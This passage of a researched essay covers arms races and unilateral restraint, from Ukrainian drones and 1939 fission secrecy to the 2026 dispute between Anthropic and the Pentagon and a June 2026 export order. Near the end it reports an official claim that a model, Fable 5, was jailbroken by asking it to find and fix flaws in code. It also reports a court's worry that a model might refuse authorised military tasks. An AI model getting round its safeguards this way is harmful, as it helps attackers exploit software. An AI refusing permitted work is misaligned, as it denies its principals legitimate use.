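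Russia and Iran also took the lead in long-range attack drones. Russia began launching Iranian Shahed drones in autumn 2022 and then built a factory to make them. By the Ukrainian air force's count, it launched more than 6,000 long-range drones in July 2025 and 810 on a single night that September. Ukraine couldn't afford to shoot down so many with missiles that cost millions of dollars each, so it developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand. Each side has repeatedly had to respond to the other's designs, as when jamming led to drones controlled through optical fibre.

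Ukraine's advantage lasted longest at sea. With almost no navy, Ukraine built remotely controlled boats packed with explosives. In February and March 2024 they sank a missile boat, a landing ship and a patrol ship. Together with missile attacks, they drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to ports further east and helped Ukraine reopen its grain exports. Russia copied these boats too and hit a Ukrainian reconnaissance ship with one in August 2025. But the boats were much less useful to Russia because Ukraine had few large ships to lose.

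Others had used cheap drones as weapons before Ukraine did. Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020. Armies would have adopted them eventually. Ukraine probably brought forward their use in very large numbers by several years, and it pushed development towards cheap, disposable machines and away from the expensive aircraft that major powers had favoured. It is hard to say how much of this was Ukraine's own doing, because a long war with too few shells would have pushed most defenders in the same direction.

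The competition may also have worsened the conduct of the war. Jamming has encouraged both sides to develop drones that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, when the pilot may have lost contact and can't call off the attack. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in January 2025 than any other weapon.

Both armies buy many of their motors, batteries, cameras and optical fibres from Chinese suppliers. China has restricted exports of drone parts since 2023, and a complete ban on sales to one side could change the balance faster than either side's engineers could.

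## Scientists and governments that acted alone in past arms races

The saboteurs at Vemork tried to slow a rival's project by force. Other people and governments have tried to change an arms race by hiding their own discoveries, giving secrets away, or renouncing a weapon in the hope that the other side would follow.

### Szilard and the missing neutrons

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make an atom release two more, and those could do the same to other atoms, the reaction would grow rapidly and release enormous energy. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other.

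Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's proposal. *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) records Wellerstein's view that they had good reasons. Nobody then knew of a nuclear process that would work this way, and Szilard had many wrong ideas along with this good one.

By January 1939, physicists in New York knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many new neutrons each split released. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found that only two groups were doing the experiment needed to find out: one at Columbia University, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot suggesting secrecy and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on it. No cable came, so in mid-March the French published their finding that fission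 releases neutrons.

Fermi had answered Szilard's first suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!", but when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him in March, he agreed to delay the Columbia papers. Once he saw the French article, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought silence would give the Americans leverage over Joliot, who would eventually have to join them because they could read his results but he could not read theirs.

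On 31 March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a Washington group doing related work promised to cooperate. Joliot replied a week later that his opinion was "to publish now".

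Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought industrial nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. If somebody else published first, his team might lose the money to develop it. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a secrecy pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a request from Fermi or Niels Bohr would have seemed more plausible. A news agency had also wrongly reported that an American team had already made the French team's discovery.

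The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) appeared on 22 April 1939. It prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, and two groups of German physicists to write to theirs. It may also have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

Joliot could defeat the pact alone because it needed both laboratories to withhold their results. He probably had less effect on the race itself, because the Columbia group had the same result within weeks and physicists in several countries were working on chain reactions. After war broke out in September, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission anyway. Joliot's article probably brought official research forward by some months in both Britain and Germany.

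### What the physicists hid in 1940

In February 1940, while the United States was still neutral, Szilard asked the *Physical Review* not to print his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He then pressed Fermi to keep secret his measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. In May, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission.

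In June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published the first step of Turner's process. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a member of a National Research Council committee, was meanwhile writing to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, dates Breit's original proposal to April. Within a few weeks of his letters, a committee of physicists controlled what American journals printed on fission. The government had told the scientists to arrange any censorship themselves.

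Weart suggests that Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons might have changed the course of the war. The material that slows a reactor's neutrons must absorb few of them. In 1940 Fermi's team measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, which is very low. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured 7.5 and concluded that graphite, a form of carbon, was unsuitable. If German physicists had seen Fermi's figure, they might have doubted Bothe's and not relied on heavy water alone.

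Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the usual story that Bothe's error cost Germany its reactor. They recalculated his results and found that German graphite was in fact too impure. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber that simple heating could not remove. American success depended on unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and hotter furnaces. Even Fermi's figure of 3.0 was probably a lucky mistake, since his team measured 4.9 when it repeated the experiment in 1942.

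The Germans also discovered much of the secret themselves. Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in the graphite in 1941, a few months after Bothe's experiment, and an army review acknowledged his finding in February 1942. The review still rejected graphite because German industry could not make a purer form in quantity. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi's measurement, and steelmakers needed all the coke they could get. Publication might have encouraged the Germans to look for purer carbon sooner, but it would not have given them a supply.

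Turner's idea was no easier to contain. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a similar route to a bomb in July 1940. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that American journals had stopped printing articles on nuclear physics, correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

In a 2015 report for MIRI, Katja Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons (summarised in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). Park and colleagues' findings also make it less certain that he slowed the project, at least for graphite.

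Szilard's most famous act was drafting a letter to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein in 1939, but this also had less effect than its reputation suggests. The letter led to a small advisory committee, and Wellerstein thinks a similar one would soon have appeared without it. In 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, used their report to take control of the work and speed it up. Wellerstein considers Bush the most important single person in starting the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He thinks Szilard mattered most by getting physicists used to having their work reviewed for security. Nobody had planned for this practice to develop into the project's military secrecy and last long after the war.

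### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project with the British mission. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The United States tested that bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested a very similar one on 29 August 1949, so the American lead was just over four years.

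Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet bomb program are fairly close. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the gain from Fuchs and three others at 18 months or more. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Flerov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, said such spies had saved one or two years at most. The Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of about two years for all the Western scientists who spied.

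These figures are all estimates by people who had a stake in the answer. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and indignant scientists from the bomb project published secret records to show how much they had done themselves. If Fuchs saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, it would have tested its first bomb between February 1950 and August 1951 without him. The CIA had predicted in 1946 that the test would come between 1950 and 1953, although its analysts later leaned towards 1953.

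Fuchs could give the Soviet project knowledge but not the uranium it needed. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, the leading historian of the project, says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Its scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, who directed the project, estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That single hidden store may have helped the reactor work as much as Fuchs helped the whole programme.

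The first Soviet reactor to produce plutonium in quantity did not start until June 1948. Los Alamos had taken a little over two years to design and test its bombs, so Soviet designers might have solved many of the same problems on their own while they waited for plutonium. They also had to check Fuchs's information, because they could not be sure it was genuine. This favours the lower estimates of how much time he saved them. But Fuchs did help them avoid designs that would not work. For instance, they knew from Los Alamos that a plutonium bomb needs explosives to squeeze its core inwards, which the Americans had learned only after working on a simpler design.

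Soviet leaders had good information long before they acted on it. The British report that had so influenced Bush reached Moscow in October 1941, but the Soviet Union was fighting for survival, and the secret-police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Soviet leaders still felt no urgency on the eve of the first American test. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. The American decision to use the bomb sped up the Soviet project more than any document Fuchs had sent. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved.

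Fuchs was also partly replaceable as a spy. *Oscar Seborer* names Theodore Hall and David Greenglass as other spies at Los Alamos, and its title raises the possibility that Seborer was the "Father of the Soviet Atomic Bomb". None of them had Fuchs's range of knowledge, but without him the Soviets would still have had a source inside the laboratory.

The year or two that the Soviet Union gained from Fuchs may have mattered more than its small share of a four-decade nuclear rivalry suggests, because the Soviet test in 1949 set off the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Without Fuchs, that debate might have come a year or more later, perhaps during the Korean War.

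### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and its power has no clear upper limit. In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to develop one urgently. All eight members present advised against it. Nobody had a design that was sure to work, and the effort would compete with atomic bomb production for scarce reactor capacity. The advisers thought America could still deter the Soviets with atomic bombs if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb first.

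They disagreed about how permanent the restraint should be. Six members thought the United States should never build such a weapon, and hoped its example would help limit the destructiveness of war. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted Washington to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought a pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could detect a test.

On 31 January 1950 President Truman asked his senior advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he decided to go ahead. Fuchs had signed a confession in London four days earlier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether this affected Truman's first order, but concludes that the Fuchs case definitely influenced his second order. Fuchs may have hoped to create a balance between the two powers, but his exposure helped speed up the next stage of the race.

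The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device, of about 10 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a 0.4-megaton weapon that used some fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb of 1.6 megatons in November 1955. The American lead was therefore about three years. By the simple pause formula, if the United States had never built the weapon and the Soviet Union had kept to the same pace, the first true hydrogen bomb test would have come about three years later.

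In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined a more realistic alternative, in which the United States waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 to start work on the superbomb. Even on pessimistic assumptions, he concluded, the first American superbomb would have come at about the same time as the first Soviet one or not long afterwards. In the meantime, the United States would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, including a half-megaton type it tested in 1952.

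A rough calculation supports him. The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's order to the 1952 test. If it had started in August 1953, the same pace would have led to a test in May 1956, six months after the Soviet bomb. This assumes that American scientists would have found the crucial design idea as quickly as Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did in early 1951, partly by luck. But six months would hardly have been enough for the Soviet Union to build a large stock of bombs and the aircraft to deliver them.

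Evidence from Soviet archives and memoirs weakens the argument of Oppenheimer's committee more than York's. Soviet physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since 1946. In March 1948, according to Restricted Data, Fuchs gave the Soviets an American design for igniting such a weapon. The Soviet government expanded the work that June, long before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas made the 1953 bomb possible, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued the work either way.

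York's argument still holds because it does not depend on Stalin reciprocating. But the new evidence makes it less likely that the Soviets would have been much slower without the American test. Some Western writers had argued that fallout from the 1952 explosion showed the Soviets how the device worked. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet weapon designer, and two colleagues later denied this, saying that Soviet scientists could not yet collect and analyse such debris properly.

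Spying did not give the Soviets a shortcut to the hydrogen bomb. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited Fuchs to the British project, wrote in a review of Holloway's history (New York Review of Books, 1995) that Fuchs had attended one Los Alamos meeting on the hydrogen bomb and passed on ideas that turned out to be misleading. Sakharov's group checked another Soviet team's early design, concluded that it would not work, and found a different one.

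A pledge not to test was the most promising proposal, since each side could have resumed work as soon as it detected a test by the other. The United States never offered one, so nobody can know how Stalin would have answered. Given his record, he would probably have refused, but York's reconstruction suggests that asking would have carried little risk.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and restrict its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States lost little militarily, because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and American commanders had little use for germs, whose effects depend on the weather and take days to appear. Nixon's advisers also saw that biological weapons could give poorer countries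 a cheap means of mass killing, so the United States had an interest in discouraging such weapons.

The Soviet government had insisted that any treaty cover chemical and biological weapons together. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons before Nixon's announcement. But the United States could hardly have signed a complete ban while it kept an offensive programme, so a treaty at that time depended on Nixon's decision to end it.

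The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. In the early 1970s, as they joined it, Soviet leaders secretly began a large expansion of their own programme, partly hidden within a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

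Nixon's decision probably didn't cause this expansion. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and influential scientists had persuaded its leaders that genetic engineering would make the weapons much more effective. Soviet officials also assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by passing false information through double agents. If he is right, one part of the US government was undermining another's effort to show that the programme had ended.

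If the United States had kept its programme, the Soviet one would probably still have grown, and the treaty would have come later, if at all. Nixon's decision therefore changed American conduct and helped establish a worldwide rule, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union. The United States lost little because its security had never depended on the weapons it gave up.

### Gorbachev's moratorium and Bush's withdrawals

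Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 after the United States had carried out more than twenty tests.

The Reagan administration wanted tests to develop new warheads and check old ones. It also pointed out that the Soviets had finished a busy series of tests just before they stopped, and it doubted that it could verify a ban. Gorbachev tried to address the doubt about verification, and in July 1986 Soviet scientists let a private American group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. American policy did not change, which suggests that verification was not the main obstacle.

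Some American politicians were more receptive. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union did too. House leaders dropped the measure that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, to avoid weakening the president's position.

President George H. W. Bush had much more success with a unilateral move in 1991. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited Gorbachev to take similar steps but did not make the American steps conditional on his reply. Gorbachev responded eight days later with broadly matching measures.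 Together, the two sides withdrew many thousands of weapons from service. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. Germany had reunited and the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe, so short-range missiles would have landed on friendly countries. He also had an urgent reason to act, because his administration wanted the Soviet government to collect its nuclear weapons while it still could. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with those weapons spread across its republics.

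Gorbachev also wanted to withdraw the tactical weapons, so it is hard to say how much Bush's announcement achieved. Moscow had already begun to bring weapons back from some places and would probably have continued. The announcement made withdrawal easier for Gorbachev to defend at home, because he could present it as a matching step instead of a retreat. It probably sped up the withdrawals by months, which mattered at the time. By May 1992 all the tactical weapons had reached Russia.

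Neither side let the other inspect what it had done. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and outsiders still cannot establish how many weapons it destroyed.

### What made rivals reciprocate

| Unilateral act | Could others check it? | Cost to the side that acted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia physicists delay papers, 1939 | Only what appeared in journals | Risk of losing credit | Joliot published |
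| Nixon renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Partly | Low | Moscow signed a treaty and secretly broke it |
| Gorbachev stops nuclear tests, 1985 | Yes, for all but the smallest tests | Moderate | Washington kept testing |
| Bush withdraws tactical weapons, 1991 | Partly | Low | Gorbachev matched it in eight days |

The Soviet test moratorium was the easiest of these acts to check, and Washington still refused to follow it. Ease of checking seems to have affected whether a country kept its promise more than whether a rival made one. Seismometers around the world would have detected a Soviet nuclear test, whereas a laboratory growing anthrax looked much like one making vaccines. In models of restraint, too, hidden progress threatens agreements that both sides would otherwise want to keep.

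Going first was easier for those with little to lose, but whether a rival followed depended on what the rival stood to lose. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev both had reason to withdraw tactical weapons from the field. In 1985, by contrast, a halt would have stopped an American weapons programme that Reagan wanted to continue. Joliot, similarly, would have risked his funding and his claim to a discovery to guard against a danger he thought remote.

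These famous cases were chosen because historians have studied them closely. They are not a representative sample, so counting successes and failures would reveal little about how often unilateral restraint works. Ord (2022), an Oxford philosopher who has drawn lessons from the history of the atomic bomb, recommends treating that history as an account of another traveller's journey through a nearby land, not as a map. The same events might also have turned out differently with slightly better or worse luck. If the coup of August 1991 had succeeded, Gorbachev would not have been there to answer Bush's offer, and Bush might never have made it.

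In October 1991, as part of his reply to Bush, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would again stop nuclear testing for a year. The Bush administration still wanted to test, but this time Congress attached a nine-month halt to a spending bill that the president was reluctant to veto. The United States carried out a nuclear test on 23 September 1992, and Bush signed the bill in October. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the halt when it ran out.

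## AI companies against the US government in 2026

Congress could halt American nuclear tests in 1992 because the government owned the weapons and paid for the tests. Private companies build frontier AI, so a government that wants to use it, or keep it from others, has to deal with them. In February 2026, the US government tried to make Anthropic supply its models for two uses the company had ruled out. In June, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two strongest models.

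### Google and Project Maven

The best-known earlier refusal concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

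Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the military, took over much of Project Maven. By 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion, many times what Google had reportedly been paid. Losing Google may have delayed the Pentagon by some months, but Maven later expanded far beyond the work Google had done. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025. The protest therefore changed Google's conduct for nearly seven years and gave Palantir a large business, but had little visible effect on what the military could do.

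### Two limits and a deadline

Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to keep working for the military. The fullest account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts and rules mostly in Anthropic's favour. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

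Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

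Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not give enough protection.

Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model already running on military systems.

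On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped the second threat by the day of the deadline.

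Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. President Trump announced the punishment at 3:47 the next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline.

### What the courts let stand

| Measure | What it ordered | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products, some of them over six months | A judge ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully in obeying it |
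| Hegseth's post, 27 February | No military contractor, supplier or partner may do any business with Anthropic | The same judge found it unlawful |
| First formal designation, March | Anthropic may not supply national security systems | The same judge found it unlawful |
| Second formal designation, March | Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

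Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The first designation relied on a law that Congress passed to deal with adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no sign that officials really feared sabotage. Their whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, after the designation had been signed, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

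The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, though they did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

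Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has it, while the Washington judges stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic trains each new model but does not control it once it is in service. The Pentagon tests every new model before using it, though no set of tests can cover everything a model might do. That concern applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was technically no riskier than those models, which left the question of whether the government trusted Anthropic.

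On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the full appeals court if necessary. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

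### Who should set the terms

The government's main argument is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By his account, the two sides largely agreed on how the military should act but disagreed about who had the right to decide.

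Another argument is that a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company's answer. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026) makes a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

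Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He claimed only a supplier's right to say what its product is fit for, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch.

A supplier has a veto only if the customer can't buy what it needs elsewhere. Hegseth's talk of a veto is hard to accept because he told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to use those vendors, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons systems where a refusal could lead to deaths. It does much less to justify Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. But the government's position would be stronger if all the leading developers refused the same lawful uses,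 because a few executives could then overrule an elected government.

### What Anthropic's refusal changed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI said the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes. It also addressed domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but largely by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later. Amodei, who led a competitor and so was not a neutral judge, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

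The Pentagon found a willing replacement the same day but took much longer to switch. In a memo of 5 March, it gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. On 20 November, Michael said that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". If so, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic in less than nine months, although this does not show how well the replacements work.

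The effect on the two disputed uses is harder to judge. The Pentagon denied wanting either, and there is no public evidence that it has used another company's models for them. Anthropic may have refused uses that the Pentagon was never going to request, or the Pentagon may now be requesting them from a supplier that will not publicise the requests.

Other companies' terms mostly moved towards the government's position. In January, before the dispute escalated, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, and Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions. But the publicity probably led OpenAI to say more about surveillance than it otherwise would have. Some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department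 of War*. Similar staff pressure had ended Google's work on Maven, but this time it did not stop OpenAI from taking the contract.

The financial cost to Anthropic is disputed. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures would cut its revenue from military contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued in California that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

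Investors backed Anthropic despite its dispute with the Pentagon. The company raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November, a record for a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon.

The successful listing does not prove that a company can safely defy the government, because the harshest measures hardly had time to work. Lin suspended them on 26 March, four weeks after Trump's post. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military and provide computing power to Anthropic. A company that trains frontier models can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer far more easily than losing its cloud suppliers. Anthropic's ability to refuse therefore depended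 on a judge's willingness to intervene as well as its own resources. The Washington court, however, declined in April to suspend the second designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Other parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Mythos, a new model that was very good at finding software flaws, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, and on 17 April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Michael himself said in May that the government was treating Mythos as a separate national security matter because of its capabilities. The Pentagon had substitutes for Claude in general use, but other agencies apparently had none as good as Mythos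 for finding software flaws, an advantage Anthropic would keep only until a competitor caught up.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an order under export-control law, which it also uses to restrict AI chips. The order required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026). It applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had released Fable that week as a limited version of Mythos, whose use it restricted because of cybersecurity fears, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

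The wording that Anthropic released covered only foreign nationals, though some summaries describe it as an order to withdraw the models altogether. Blocking connections from other countries would not have been enough, because many foreign nationals live in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. Its older models stayed available.

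According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safety controls. Officials gave details of only one method, and only orally, in which a user asks the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Programmers make such requests every day, but a model that can find flaws in order to fix them can also help an attacker find flaws to exploit.

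Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If that is true, the suspension denied attackers very little. Anthropic also suspected that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

These claims came from Anthropic, whose product the government had just stopped, and they do not fully answer the government's concern. GPT-5.5 might match Fable on a few minor flaws and still be less dangerous overall. Fable was a limited version of a stronger model, so officials may have feared that a jailbreak would expose abilities that no public rival had. Anthropic countered that it had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI safety body and others, and that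 nobody had found a way to bypass them completely.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos to some trusted American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both Mythos and Fable 5, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The suspension had lasted about two and a half weeks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no general American law required developers to get approval for a new model.

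### Stopping a company and compelling one

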